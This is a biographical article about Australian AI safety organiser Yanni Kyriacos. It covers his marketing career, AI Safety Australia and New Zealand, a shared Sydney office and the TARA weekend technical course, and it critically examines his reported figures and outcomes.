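# Yanni Kyriacos: from marketing to AI safety organising in Australia and New Zealand

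## From media and advertising to AI safety, 2010 to 2024

Yanni Kyriacos is an Australian organiser who recruits and trains people to work on AI safety. He founded and directs the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a free 14-week course that programmers take on Saturdays alongside a job or a degree. TARA (2026) accepted about 75 people in six Asia-Pacific cities for its first round of the year. Before TARA, he co-founded a community organisation, AI Safety Australia and New Zealand (AIS ANZ). He had previously worked in media sales and advertising, and he also had a job marketing software while AIS ANZ was still a part-time project.

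AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. It includes technical research, such as studying the inner workings of AI models or testing them for dangerous abilities, and governance, meaning the laws, standards and public bodies that might keep the technology in check. Many of the field's people and much of its money come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good. Effective altruists compare causes as different as malaria, factory farming and AI, partly by how few people already work on each. They call this neglectedness, a word Kyriacos uses often. He has published most of his opinions on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

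Kyriacos has a degree in social science, with a focus on criminology, from the University of New South Wales. Most of his work is field-building, which means bringing people, money and institutions into a field rather than doing its research. A field-builder might run a course, a conference or a shared office, or advise a software engineer on how to change careers.

### The jobs

Almost everything public about his earlier career comes from short biographies that he or his own organisations wrote. The degree and most of the dates rest on a single page at Stackforce, a recruiting site that appears to have copied his LinkedIn profile by machine. It gives this chronology:

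| Dates | Organisation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| April 2010 to July 2013 | News Corp Australia | Various media sales roles |
| March 2014 to March 2016 | LinkedIn | Content strategist |
| March 2016 to July 2022 | Various advertising agencies | Strategist, senior strategist, strategy director |
| April 2017 to January 2021 | The Deli Women and Children's Centre | Management committee member |
| April 2020 to March 2023 | RESULTS Australia | Advisory board; fundraising, marketing and media committee |
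| July 2022 to July 2025 | AIS ANZ | Co-founder and director |
| October 2022 to May 2024 | Spark Wave | Head of marketing and growth |
| March 2024 to August 2024 | Giving What We Can | Growth advisory board |

Little information is available about the first two jobs beyond their titles. Media sales usually means selling advertising space to companies and their agencies, and a content strategist plans what an organisation publishes and for whom. Kyriacos wrote in a forum argument that he had been a whistle-blower at News Corp and had found it extremely difficult. The argument was about whether safety-minded people should take jobs at AI companies so that they can expose wrongdoing. He did not say what he had reported at News Corp, and nobody else has confirmed his account. He added that he had tried to change the culture of several organisations, which he described as somewhere between extremely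 hard and impossible.

Kyriacos spent the longest stretch in agency work. A strategist at an advertising agency works out whom a campaign should reach and what it should tell them, before the creative staff make anything. Kyriacos has said he took a rule of thumb from that work, that the more narrowly you target a message, the more likely you are to miss. He recalled that television advertisements for cars all looked the same because they had to reach millions of people, and that a bad one could do little damage for the same reason, whereas a highly personalised email carried more risk. Years later he cited this in arguing that 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, should take OpenAI's vacancies off its job board.

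Kyriacos's best-documented job is the one at Spark Wave, which builds software businesses aimed at social problems. He looked after two of its products: Positly, which recruits participants for online studies, and GuidedTrack, a tool for building surveys and simple apps. In *About my job head of marketing spark wave*, he posted his to-do list because he was short of time to write a full description of the role. Judging by the list, the marketing team was very small, possibly just him. He was interviewing customers and using their answers to write a marketing strategy. He was also testing advertising on Google, Reddit and Facebook, and set aside an hour a day to adjust the ads already running. His other tasks included checking whether one product's pricing tiers would lose customers, looking again at competitors' platforms, reviewing landing pages, and investigating a fault in Google Analytics.

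His biographies give different lengths for this career. The one TARA publishes puts his time in marketing and strategy at "a decade" and lists News Corp, LinkedIn, the agencies and Spark Wave as employers. His Giving What We Can biography, from his time at Spark Wave, gives 14 years in the corporate world, and his profile on Manifund, a website where projects ask for funding, also gives 14 years. Stackforce's dates mostly explain the difference. They run from April 2010 to May 2024, which is 14 years and a month, including an eight-month gap before LinkedIn. Without the media sales, the jobs at LinkedIn, the agencies and Spark Wave add up to nine years and eleven months. Both figures are therefore defensible, though TARA's works only if News Corp is left out.

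### Charity boards and the Edge internship

According to the dates on Stackforce, Kyriacos was giving time to charities five years before he became involved in AI safety. The first was The Deli, a women's and children's centre. In 2020 he joined RESULTS Australia, which campaigns against global poverty. He says it works almost exclusively by getting citizens to talk directly to politicians. In 2024 he spent five months on the growth advisory board of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. His biographies on Giving What We Can and Manifund also list Crime Stoppers NSW, but the Stackforce page and TARA's biography leave it out, and no source gives dates for it.

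In late 2024, when Kyriacos was asking donors to fund the launch of TARA, he had never run a technical course. He cited as evidence an eight-week internship at Edge, a marketing agency where he had been associate strategy director. He wrote that he had developed and led the programme, from recruitment to final delivery, for six students with backgrounds ranging from design to account management. He said he also matched each intern with a mentor and secured a real brief from RESULTS Australia.

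The advertising press covered what looks like the same internship. Regan (2022) reported in *Edge's intern program ends in pitch-winning work* that final-year university students had spent eight weeks on a brief from RESULTS, which wanted sign-ups for its first fundraising climb of Mount Kosciuszko. The interns presented three creative approaches, and the charity agreed to launch the event with one of them. A manager at RESULTS said the pitch had "totally blown away" her team. B&T's *Edge Interns Surprise With Results International Pitch Win* (2022) adds little independent evidence, because its nearly identical wording suggests that both outlets worked from one press release.

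The internship and its result are therefore well supported, but the only evidence for his part in it is his own proposal. Neither report names him or gives the number of interns. The word "developed" also needs qualifying because, according to Regan, Edge had launched the scheme in 2018 and already ran it with weekly lectures from department heads, mentoring and sessions with the agency's leaders. Kyriacos may well have redesigned it or built the 2022 edition, but he had an existing structure to work with. Finding the client was probably not hard either, since by Stackforce's dates he was then on the RESULTS advisory board.

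Kyriacos had recruited a small group, found them mentors and got them to a deadline with a satisfied client, which is much of what running a course requires. This doesn't show whether he could teach machine learning, but his plan for TARA left that to a hired teaching assistant. Ryan Kidd, the donor who paid for the whole project, seems to have relied on other evidence. Kidd, who co-directs the AI safety research programme MATS, wrote beneath the proposal that Kyriacos's "operations and marketing ability" had impressed him, and cited a careers conference and a series of seminars. He disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to AIS ANZ.

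### Marketing as an organiser's skill

Kyriacos thinks his years in marketing were close to ideal preparation. He wrote on the EA Forum that he was "pretty confident" marketing is among the top one to three skill bases for anyone who wants to build a community or movement. He meant marketing in an older and wider sense than advertising, and explained it using the textbook four Ps: product (what is on offer and how good it is), price (what it costs the person taking it up), place (where and how they get it) and promotion (how they hear about it).

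He also ranked mass-market companies such as Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Coca-Cola as the best places to learn marketing, followed by consulting firms. Kyriacos's own biographies list no mass-market company among his employers. Agency strategists work mostly on promotion, the one P that he complains people mistake for all of marketing. Spark Wave is the first job where the sources show him also dealing with the product and its price.

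The monthly meetups that he later ran for AIS ANZ make a fair test of the claim, because he published the numbers. After eight months in five cities, Kyriacos reported about ten people at each meetup, half of them new. The four Ps describe the set-up well enough:

- The product was a casual gathering, which Kyriacos, in *Year 2 Funding Proposal*, calls a "soft-entry point" for people who want to meet the community in person.
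- The price was low, since the organisation bought the food and drink and a newcomer mostly gave up some time.
- The place was the newcomer's own city: Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Canberra or Wellington.
- The promotion was LinkedIn and email, which he credits with bringing most people in.

He then calculated the cost per connection. Forty meetups at $75 each for food and drink came to $3,000, and marketing added $600. Five new people per city per month made 200 newcomers. Assuming each made three connections, he arrived at 600 connections at $6 each.

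The arithmetic is right, but three connections per newcomer is a guess. If each newcomer made only one useful contact, the cost per connection would be $18. A connection between two newcomers would also be counted twice. The $3,600 excludes his salary, which a grant was paying, and volunteers' hours. Even so, $18 a head for 200 people, including $3 for promotion, is cheap, and someone with a decade in advertising ought to be able to achieve it.

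The meetup figures don't show that marketing belongs in the top three. There was no comparison city where a good host with no marketing background ran the same event, and Kyriacos wrote that the meetups would be impossible without the volunteers who booked the venues, paid up front for the food and greeted people at the door. Finding and keeping such volunteers is also a skill, and it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four Ps. The figures also don't measure whether any of those 600 connections led to a job or a project, which is what matters for a field-builder.

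Kyriacos also brought planning methods and expectations about punctuality from industry. When he began organising full-time on a 52-week grant, he set aside four and a half weeks for interviews, a review of what already existed, and strategy, using the standard marketing headings of segmentation, targeting and positioning. He set aside another week and a half for planning. After meeting more than 100 people in AI safety over six months, he complained that many arrived late, unprepared or not at all. He wrote that people in his old line of work took punctuality and preparation for granted. If his complaint was accurate, the ordinary office discipline he brought was perhaps scarcer in the field than marketing skill. One reader guessed that the field selects for people who care little about social norms.

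### How he came to AI safety

There seems to be no full account in Kyriacos's own words of how he came to effective altruism or AI safety. The order of events is known only roughly, and the earliest dates are uncertain.

According to Stackforce, he co-founded AIS ANZ in July 2022, the month his agency work ended and three months before he joined Spark Wave. If that is right, the job at Spark Wave did not lead him to the cause. But in a funding proposal, Kyriacos dates the start of his organising to 2022 on one page and to 2021 on another. He also took the governance track of AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Stackforce gives no date for the course, so he may have taken it before or after he began organising.

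His views on AI safety become visible in 2023. In an undated post he shared a newsletter by Nik Samoylov, founder of the Campaign for AI Safety, and described himself as an advocate for it. On 15 August, in *Am I taking crazy pills?*, Kyriacos (2023) asked why effective altruists were not pushing for an indefinite pause in developing more capable AI. In another early post he asked who was testing the messages that AI safety groups put to the public. This work was still a sideline. He and his co-founder, Chris Leong, together spent less than ten hours in a normal week on AIS ANZ, and in a letter he was sending to politicians in early 2024 he still mentioned a "day job building startups".

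Kyriacos came closest to stating a motive about two years into AI safety work, by his own count. He wrote that he could not shake the feeling that everyone dying painlessly overnight because of AI would be less bad than hundreds of millions of people living in poverty, or the suffering of farmed animals. One reader replied that most of those people would probably rather live. Kyriacos said the feeling made him suspicious of his own reasons. He thought he did the work partly out of some sense of the loss of future generations, but "mainly because AI Safety still feels so neglected", so his own contribution would make more difference there. This explains why he stayed in the field, but not who or what first persuaded him that the risk was real.

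Kyriacos reasons like an effective altruist here, but he has written that he never calls himself an EA, though many in the movement would call him one. He says the label marks membership of a group, and he only wants to describe his views. Posting from an older forum account, yanni, he said that he did not fit the type and had got things done by being "Entrepreneurial" and choosing neglected areas.

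In May 2024, a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grant-maker, allowed him to run AIS ANZ full-time. He left Spark Wave that month. By August, according to Stackforce, he had also paused his work for Giving What We Can to focus on AIS ANZ.

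## Running AI Safety Australia and New Zealand

AIS ANZ was two or three years old when the grant let Kyriacos work on it full-time. He has dated its start to both 2021 and 2022, and the earlier year may come from Leong's own projects. Leong announced a Sydney AI Safety Fellowship in December 2021 and launched AI Safety Melbourne in June 2022, a month before the founding date on Kyriacos's LinkedIn profile. In *AI Safety Australia and New Zealand*, a group page on the technical discussion site Alignment Forum, Leong names himself as the only organiser.

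The two men worked part-time until April 2024. In a funding appeal posted on Manifund around the end of March 2025, Kyriacos says they tried more than 15 kinds of event in that period, from casual meetups to unconferences, where attendees set the programme. They also led at least three AI Safety Fundamentals courses, started chapters in Brisbane and Melbourne, and held a city retreat and a trial farmstay retreat. They ran two grassroots campaigns with Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on AI policy. The newsletter reached 118 subscribers and the Facebook group 294 members. Kyriacos gives no attendance figures for this period, so it is hard to tell which formats worked.

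The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) then paid for a year of full-time work, from May 2024 to May 2025. A secondary listing puts the grant at $77,000, paid through Good Ancestors, but that figure is unconfirmed and Kyriacos's appeal doesn't give the amount. Leong moved on to other interests, leaving Kyriacos as the only staff member. Kyriacos wrote that he was running the organisation by himself only "in theory", because Leong and people at EA Australia and Good Ancestors had helped him significantly. He thought the project would have been "insane to start" without that network.

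### Three stages for members

Kyriacos wanted his programmes to address the difficulties people actually had. Two weeks into his planning, he posted *please help me find research on aspiring ai safety folk* on the EA Forum, asking whether anyone had interviewed people trying to enter the field and then measured how much each difficulty held them back. Nobody replied, so he did the research himself. He interviewed 35 people in Australia and New Zealand for about an hour each, then surveyed 37 people about the difficulties that had come up.

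The survey scored each obstacle from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). A shortage of well-paid local jobs scored highest, at 3.11, just ahead of a lack of mentorship at 3.03. Confusion about how much training a job would require scored 2.72. Difficulty finding career advice had the second-lowest score, 1.75. Kyriacos warned that he was neither a social scientist nor a statistician. The survey's 37 answers are also too few to rank obstacles with similar scores.

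In the fuller version of his appeal, Kyriacos sorts the organisation's work into three stages, each starting from a request a member might make for help. The results in this table are his own counts from 3 May 2024 to 27 March 2025.

| Stage | What the member wants | Main activities | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | To hear about jobs, courses, events and grants | Newsletter, LinkedIn page, Facebook group | Newsletter: 118 to 454 subscribers; LinkedIn: 0 to 749 followers; Facebook: 478 to more than 700 members |
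| Connect | To meet other people in the field | City meetups, online networking, careers conference, shared office | 350+ people at meetups; 43 attendees online; 55+ at the conference |
| Grow | To get past whatever is stopping them from contributing | Career calls, help with grant applications, introductions to collaborators, support for new projects, TARA | About 45 career calls; three volunteer projects supported, including TARA |

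This plan could do little about the top obstacle, because a community group with one employee can pass on vacancies but can't create many jobs. Kyriacos did make new jobs and organisations one of his three strategic goals, which he hoped to reach by helping people win grants and start projects. The career calls were meant to help a member write a concrete plan. In the survey, difficulty with making and following a career plan scored 2.56, which made it a more serious problem than getting advice, which few people found difficult.

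### Meetups and their cost

The monthly meetups were the easiest way to get involved. In a notice titled *Melbourne, Australia*, an organiser using the name dual-salmon announced the first Melbourne meetup for a Tuesday evening in August at the Clyde Hotel, with more to follow on the last Tuesday of each month. The organiser promised informal talk about careers and training, and said newcomers needed no prior knowledge. The notice appeared in the online community of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more capable AI.

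By March 2025 Kyriacos was reporting more than 350 different participants in six cities over nine months. He said they had made more than 700 connections for a total of $3,600 in food, drink and marketing, or no more than $6 each. Those totals work out to about $5 per connection and $10 per participant. The cost per participant is more reliable because it needs only a headcount. The 700 connections are again an estimate, at two per participant instead of the three per newcomer he had assumed earlier.

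The exact cost per head is uncertain, partly because Kyriacos's attendance figures vary. When he asked for money for a Sydney office early in 2025, he said more than 160 different people had attended the meetups. He estimated 200 newcomers in his own analysis after eight months, but the figure in the March appeal is 350. At his usual rate of five newcomers per city per month, six cities would have produced about 270 in nine months. He may have found better records or started counting differently, but he doesn't explain the jump. The $3,600 is also the sum he had earlier given for eight months in five cities, so it probably leaves out the food and drink for the later meetups.

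Kyriacos made a similar estimate for the online networking. Four sessions drew 43 attendees, and the platform cost $200, or less than $5 a head. He thought the sessions had produced 110 to 215 connections, roughly two and a half to five per person. Satisfaction averaged 76%.

### The careers conference and the hiring managers

The largest event of the year was the AI Safety Careers Conference, which Kyriacos meant to hold annually. It sold out four and a half weeks early. The office proposal puts attendance at 57, with 15 speakers. The recommendation score was 88.8%, but Kyriacos doesn't say whether that is the share of people who would recommend the conference or an average rating, or how many people answered. Ryan Kidd spoke there without a fee and later cited the event among his reasons for backing Kyriacos, which is some outside evidence that it went well.

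A smaller series, called Ask The Hiring Manager, came closer to the shortage of jobs that had topped the survey. In each online session, job seekers could question somebody who was recruiting. Kyriacos reports three results:

- LawAI, a legal research institute, drew 14 people live and 31 views of the recording. He says the session contributed to more than 65 applications from the region.
- SPAR, which pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, drew 5 people live and 58 views of the recording.
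- One candidate progressed to a work trial at Sage, another organisation in the field.

There were more LawAI applications than live attendees and views combined (45), so many of the applicants must have heard about the vacancy some other way, perhaps through the newsletter. Even so, the work trial is the only step towards a particular job that Kyriacos lists among the year's results. The sessions had a satisfaction score of 78%, slightly higher than that of the networking events, but he dropped them because they took more organising than one employee could sustain.

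He also had about 75 calls in ten months, by his count. Roughly 45 were career advice, 17 were with people who wanted to volunteer or take part, and 13 were about possible partnerships. The 12 volunteers he had recruited by March coordinated the meetups, edited the newsletter and sat on a committee for TARA. He did marketing for other groups as well, and says his campaigns brought peak attendances of 23 and 21 to Good Ancestors' online consultations on AI regulation.

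Kyriacos concluded that moving to full-time leadership had shown "significant impact multiplication", and that more staff would achieve even more. The newsletter had nearly quadrupled in 11 months, but a large increase in activity was to be expected after he went from sharing ten hours a week to working full-time.

Nearly all the results Kyriacos lists measure activity, such as subscribers, attendees, calls and satisfaction scores. None shows how many people changed careers. His plan for the following year set a target of more than 25% of conference attendees moving into AI safety roles within 12 months, and more than 50% within 24 months. He also intended to check on people six and 12 months after advising them. In March 2025 it was too early for most of these checks, and he warned that, as the sole employee, he would have to choose between measuring programmes and running them. Stackforce's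 copy of his later LinkedIn profile lists more subscribers and advice sessions, but not how many people got jobs.

### The shared office in Sydney

Kyriacos wrote that many of the interviews had "a tinge of sadness", and 14 of the 36 people who answered a survey question on loneliness said they often or always felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career. He also began looking into shared offices in Sydney and Melbourne, partly because of this loneliness and partly because an office might make independent work easier to sustain.

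He found a host in the Sydney Knowledge Hub, a centre at the University of Sydney that helps turn research into businesses. It already housed two AI safety organisations, Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence. By Kyriacos's account, it offered eight desks, meeting rooms and four bookings a year of a larger venue for $31,002. It would pay half the running costs as a sponsor, and wanted to spend about $100,000 on fitting out an empty room. The Knowledge Hub would manage the building, while the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH), as he called the office, would choose its own members. A steering committee from AIS ANZ, Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence would approve them.

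In early 2025, while waiting for larger funders to decide, he asked donors on Manifund for $5,167, a sixth of the annual price, to hold the office space through March and April. Kidd paid all of it. He argued that this was very cheap, and that shared offices elsewhere had helped produce organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities. About 12 Australians had also been through MATS, Kidd's research programme, and had done well.

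Kidd's reservations were mostly about the office's future. His grant covered only two months, so a larger funder would have to take over soon. He also worried that the city might not have enough strong people or new organisations to fill the office, since the University of Sydney ranked 69th in the world for computer science and, as far as he knew, had no research group dedicated to AI safety. He encouraged Kyriacos to help new groups get started there.

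The office found a larger funder in the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which gave it $38,000 around mid-June 2025. This was not one of the two funders Kyriacos had named, the LTFF and the Future of Life Institute. Two volunteers, Hunter Jay and Zac Broeren, had probably taken over by then. In a 2026 funding proposal for the Sydney AI Safety Space (SASS), as the office is now called, Jay counts that grant as the new team's and calls Kyriacos's version "a previous iteration". He doesn't say when or why the new team took over. Kyriacos therefore arranged the site, the terms and the first money, but ran the office for only a few months.

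The office's membership rose from 10 in June 2025 to 17 in April 2026. Kyriacos had aimed to welcome at least 30 different people in the first year, but Jay's figures count members at a given time, so they don't show whether the office met that target. The office has since moved from the university to Broad Church, a building in Chippendale. Jay expected to pay $56,000 for the following 12 months, with eight desks in use on average, which is about 80% more than the Knowledge Hub's original price for eight desks. He expected member fees to bring in about $14,000 and had $33,000 in hand. He asked for at least $20,000 to keep the office open until July 2027. Brayden McLean, who works at the AI company Anthropic, gave $10,000 in June 2026.

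Lyptus Research, which studies how well AI models carry out cyberattacks, now at least partly answers Kidd's worry about new organisations. Jay says Sean Peters, Jack Payne and Slava Chalnev were working independently at the office before Lyptus was founded, and he claims "some credit" for bringing them together. He sits on Lyptus's board and made the claim while asking for money, and the three might have met anyway in such a small field. Still, Kyriacos had hoped for this sort of result when he set a target of at least five projects or job changes that would not have happened without the office. Jay says the office has also supported a hackathon, TARA and a fellowship that Leong helps to run.

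Jay mainly worries that members will leave for larger hubs, especially San Francisco, and that growing too fast will dilute the office's technical culture. He thinks the risk of people leaving is lower than it was a year earlier.

### The 2025 appeal and his departure

The LTFF money was due to run out in May 2025. In his March appeal, Kyriacos asked for $121,070 to keep AIS ANZ going for another 12 months, and said it would have to rely on volunteers alone unless the money came within two months. His salary made up $96,000 of the total. The other $25,070 was for marketing and running events, including a 20% margin for unexpected costs.

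He described the salary as conservative and compared it with six jobs at other AI safety organisations. Four had pay ranges that started above it. The range for an events job at FAR.AI included it, and an operations associate at the Center for AI Safety would have earned less. The comparison mostly supports that description, although several of those employers hire in the United States, where pay is generally higher than in Australia.

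The $121,070 appeal seems to have failed, at least on Manifund. The transactions on Yanni Kyriacos's Manifund account include donations for TARA and the Sydney office but none for this appeal. A grant made elsewhere wouldn't appear there, but the dates on his LinkedIn profile also suggest that he didn't get the funding. He started freelancing for AI safety organisations in May 2025, the month the existing grant ended, and stopped being a director of AIS ANZ in July. By then the newsletter had passed 500 subscribers, compared with the 966 he had hoped for after a second funded year.

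AIS ANZ has paid staff again. Michael Kerrison is its director, and Emma Humphrey leads its community work in New Zealand. In a 2026 request for conference travel grants, AIS ANZ reports that Kerrison secured "over 100K for 1.5 years" from Coefficient Giving, the large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The request doesn't give the currency, but even in US dollars, a little over 100,000 would be much less per year than Kyriacos had asked for. It is unclear when Kerrison took over, or whether volunteers ran the organisation in the meantime.

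The new team has put more effort into New Zealand, where Kyriacos had meetups in Auckland and Wellington. According to the proposal, Humphrey built a group of more than 350 people in Christchurch in six months, through more than 25 events. AI Safety ANZ has invited academics, officials, business leaders and journalists to its *AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026*, two days of talks and workshops in Christchurch with a broader programme than a careers event.

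The organisation and the office that Kyriacos started still work together under separate managers. In 2026 AIS ANZ arranged an online panel about the Australian parliament's inquiry into AI. The office streamed the panel, provided pizza and offered help to anyone who wanted to write a submission. The page for Sydney AI Safety Space's *Sydney Watch Party* lists 26 attendees.

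## TARA, the part-time technical course

A beginner can learn the main ideas of AI safety in an online discussion course, and a skilled researcher can apply to a fellowship such as MATS. Moving from the course to a fellowship is harder, because fellowship applicants are expected to have practical experience of machine learning. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches those skills in five weeks, but it is full-time, based in the UK and very selective. In his proposal for TARA, Kyriacos argued that ARENA was out of reach for most people in Australia and New Zealand, who would have to go overseas and take a long break from work.

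In May 2024 AIS ANZ interviewed 21 local people it considered strong technical prospects about what was holding them back, then sent them a survey. They were probably among the 35 people Kyriacos interviewed that year. He wrote that TARA would address five of their ten biggest obstacles. Posting as yanni in *yanni's shortform*, he had also written that technical people told him they struggled to find time to study while working, faced a vast amount of material with no clear way through it, and needed discipline over a long period. A weekly class with a set syllabus could plausibly help with all of these, though not with the shortage of local jobs, which was the top obstacle in his wider survey.

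Kyriacos kept ARENA's curriculum and changed the timetable. He had considered a residential bootcamp like ARENA's, but estimated that flights and housing would multiply the budget by five to ten.

### The pilot in Sydney and Melbourne

The first course ran from 1 March to 31 May 2025. According to TARA's report on the pilot, the organisers had about seven weeks between announcing the course and starting it. They received 46 applications and chose 21 people from the written forms, without interviews. The group included full-time software engineers, students and academic machine learning researchers.

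Participants met in their own city every Saturday from 9:30 am to 5 pm. After an hour's lecture they programmed in pairs, with one person writing code while the other checked it, and they changed partners each week. Dan Wilhelm, the paid teaching assistant, helped both cities remotely. Outside the Saturday sessions, participants studied for an average of three hours and 25 minutes a week. The EA Forum version of the report, also by TARA, sets out the syllabus:

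- **Weeks 1 to 3:** neural networks and optimisation, the process of adjusting a network's internal numbers until its answers improve.
- **Weeks 4 to 8:** transformers, the design behind most language models, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained model are doing.
- **Weeks 9 to 11:** evaluations, or how to design tests of a model's abilities and behaviour.
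- **Weeks 12 to 14:** a project, which every participant had to present.

TARA took about a week to cover one day of ARENA, so the whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks, and the 11 taught weeks covered less than half of it. The organisers left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and several participants asked for it afterwards. The hardest week was the eighth, on OthelloGPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Researchers use it to study whether a model forms an internal picture of the board.

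To discourage people from dropping out, the organisers took a bond of A$150 from each participant. Anyone who attended at least 10 of the 14 Saturdays and completed a project got A$165 back. Forfeited bonds probably covered the A$15 bonuses, since the 19 people who finished received a total of A$285 extra and the two who didn't would have forfeited A$300.

The projects included adding tests to a public library of AI evaluations and studying whether language models plan ahead. Zac Broeren, who later became TARA's technical programme manager, worked on a chess-playing model. He used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, then altered that activity to see what changed. Another participant was writing a research paper based on a project on removing bioweapons knowledge from a language model.

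The organisers had expected participants of different abilities to learn from each other in rotating pairs, but some participants felt that the mismatch slowed them down, and some partners were not fully engaged. Seven of the 19 finishers thought the course was about the right length, seven thought it was a little too long and five a little too short. The organisers concluded that 14 weeks was a good length, which is reasonable because the complaints were nearly balanced, although most finishers would have changed it.

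Kyriacos had help building the pilot. His proposal named him as project leader and promised "hands-on support" from a technical committee of Ruben Castaing, Lily Stelling, Matt Fisher and Nelson Gardner-Challis. Castaing and Gardner-Challis wrote the pilot report, with assistance from Kyriacos and Wilhelm, and it lists the two of them as contacts for anyone who wants to copy the course. In his March 2025 funding appeal, Kyriacos listed TARA among the volunteer projects that AIS ANZ supported. His biography for the 2026 relaunch says he "ran TARA v1". That is fair if it means he proposed the course, raised the money and directed the organisation behind it, but Castaing and Gardner-Challis seem to have done much of the detailed work, and Wilhelm did the teaching.

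### Results against the targets

The proposal set numerical targets, which makes the pilot easier to judge than most of Kyriacos's earlier projects.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| 25 participants | 21 |
| At least 80% finish | 19 of 21 (90%) |
| Satisfaction above 4 out of 5 | Average recommendation score of 9.43 out of 10 |
| More than 25% of final projects of publishable quality | Two research outputs published by the six-month follow-up |
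| More than 50% in AI safety roles within 12 months | 29% at six months; 9 of 15 tracked graduates in a role or fellowship within a year |

The completion rate is the strongest result. Only two people dropped out of the course, which took up 14 Saturdays. All 19 who finished answered the final survey, and on average they put their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8%. Taken literally, that means about eight of them would have completed it without TARA, and the course accounted for the other 11. People tend to be optimistic about studying alone, so TARA's contribution may have been larger.

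The career results are harder to interpret. By the time of the pilot report, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme and three others had part-time AI safety roles, which the report attributes directly to their project work. At six months, TARA reported that 29% had won further competitive fellowships and 29% had moved into AI safety roles. The 29% cannot be a share of all 19 graduates, because five would be 26% and six 32%. The follow-up may have reached 14 or 17 people, or TARA may have divided by the 21 who started. Some people may also be counted in both groups.

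The one-year figure comes from a recruitment notice, TARA's *One week left* (2026), which reports that 60% of the 2025 graduates surveyed, or nine of the 15 TARA had tracked, had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role. If none of the four untracked graduates had done so, the figure would be nine of 19, or 47%. If all four had, it would be 68%. Including the two people who dropped out would lower the 47% to 43%. The true figure is probably nearer 47%, since people who have found a position are more likely to answer a careers survey.

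The original target also counted only roles, not fellowships. Among the tracked graduates, TARA would have met it only if at least eight of the nine were in roles, and it doesn't report how many were. Even so, it is a good result if nearly half the graduates of a cheap weekend course moved further into the field within a year. It is unclear how much of this TARA caused, since some of these people were already capable and motivated enough to get there by another route. The 25 rejected applicants would have made a useful, if imperfect, comparison group.

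Two of the pilot's survey results changed when TARA advertised the 2026 course. The first was the average recommendation score of 9.43 out of 10, which became "94% of participants would recommend the program". That is a different measure, since an average of 9.43 could mean that every participant would recommend the course or that one or two would not. The 94% also can't be a share of the 19 people surveyed, because 18 out of 19 is 95%. Kyriacos lists a "94.30% recommendation score" on his profile, so the figure is probably the average multiplied by ten. By July 2026 TARA was using the more accurate phrase "likelihood-to-recommend", with a figure of 90%.

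The second change made the course look better than it was. In the pilot report, 15 of 19 graduates (79%) said they had become more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety, and one had become less motivated because the material was so difficult. The relaunch announcement gives the share who became more motivated as 89%, which would be 17 of 19. No combination of the published answers produces 17, so the figure is either a mistake or comes from a later survey that TARA doesn't mention.

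### The cost and the donor

The pilot cost A$18,880, about A$4,000 under budget. That is A$899 for each of the 21 participants, the advertised figure, or A$994 for each person who finished. Each extra student would have cost A$382, until the group became too large for one teaching assistant. The Sydney Knowledge Hub and the company Bellroy helped keep costs down by each hosting one group for free.

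These figures exclude most of the organisers' time. A reader called Jay commented on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, that the results were very impressive for the budget. TARA's summary now notes that the organisers either volunteered or were paid from other grants. According to the reply to Jay, the cost would otherwise have been "much higher", though the format would still be an estimated five to 15 times cheaper than in-person fellowships. The reply also gave the unpaid work as part of the reason the pilot might look more than 20 times cheaper.

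The correction matters because Kyriacos was on a full-time grant during the pilot. He was then asking for a salary of $96,000 for the following year. Even if that figure was in Australian dollars, each month of his time would have added about A$380 per participant. The pilot report also predicts that later rounds will cost more as volunteer jobs become paid ones.

Ryan Kidd had paid for the whole project, which Kyriacos budgeted at US$14,901. In a comment beneath Kyriacos's proposal, Kidd praised ARENA's curriculum and called the weekend version well considered. Meeting students and software engineers at Australian conferences had convinced him there was demand. He also thought the cost per participant was low, at US$459 to US$596 depending on whether the organisers had to hire rooms. He thought he probably knew more about Australian talent than other funders did.

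Kidd's first worry was that Kyriacos had not yet found a teaching assistant. Kidd expected that to become much easier with funding, and Wilhelm's appointment proved him right. His second worry was that graduates might use their new skills to make AI more capable instead of safer.

Besides his advisory role at AIS ANZ and his talk at its careers conference, Kidd declared that he was an Australian citizen with personal and professional links to the country's AI safety and EA communities. Other Australian conferences had paid for his travel and accommodation. He has since become an adviser to TARA. His own fellowship, MATS, could benefit from TARA, since the pilot report presents the course as preparation for programmes like MATS.

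Kidd was not an independent judge of Kyriacos's work, so his support is weaker evidence of the project's quality than a stranger's grant would have been. None of this suggests that the grant was improper, and few people were better placed than Kidd to judge what such a course should teach.

### Where the graduates go

Kidd suggested addressing his second worry by selecting applicants for their values as well as their technical skill. Kyriacos shares the worry, and has called people who work on capabilities at big AI companies "either extremely confused or callous". Yet the pilot chose people without interviewing them, and its report proposes improving selection by testing coding ability and commitment. The first eight weeks teach how neural networks and transformers work, which is useful to anyone building more powerful models. TARA has not published how many graduates took capabilities jobs,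 though nothing suggests that many did. It also has not reported what the six tracked graduates without a fellowship or safety role are doing.

The donor and the founder differ more clearly on emigration. Kidd noted that Australians can get British and American work visas fairly easily and so can move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area for AI safety jobs, which he seems to have considered an advantage. Kyriacos saw losing people as a problem. He expected governments in many countries to take AI safety seriously soon, and feared that they would neglect the most extreme risks unless people worried about those risks were there to take part. He wanted local organisers to persuade talented people to stay, or to bring in so many newcomers that losing some wouldn't matter. In his proposal for TARA, for example, he wrote that Australia would probably create an AI Safety Institute, which would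 need technical staff.

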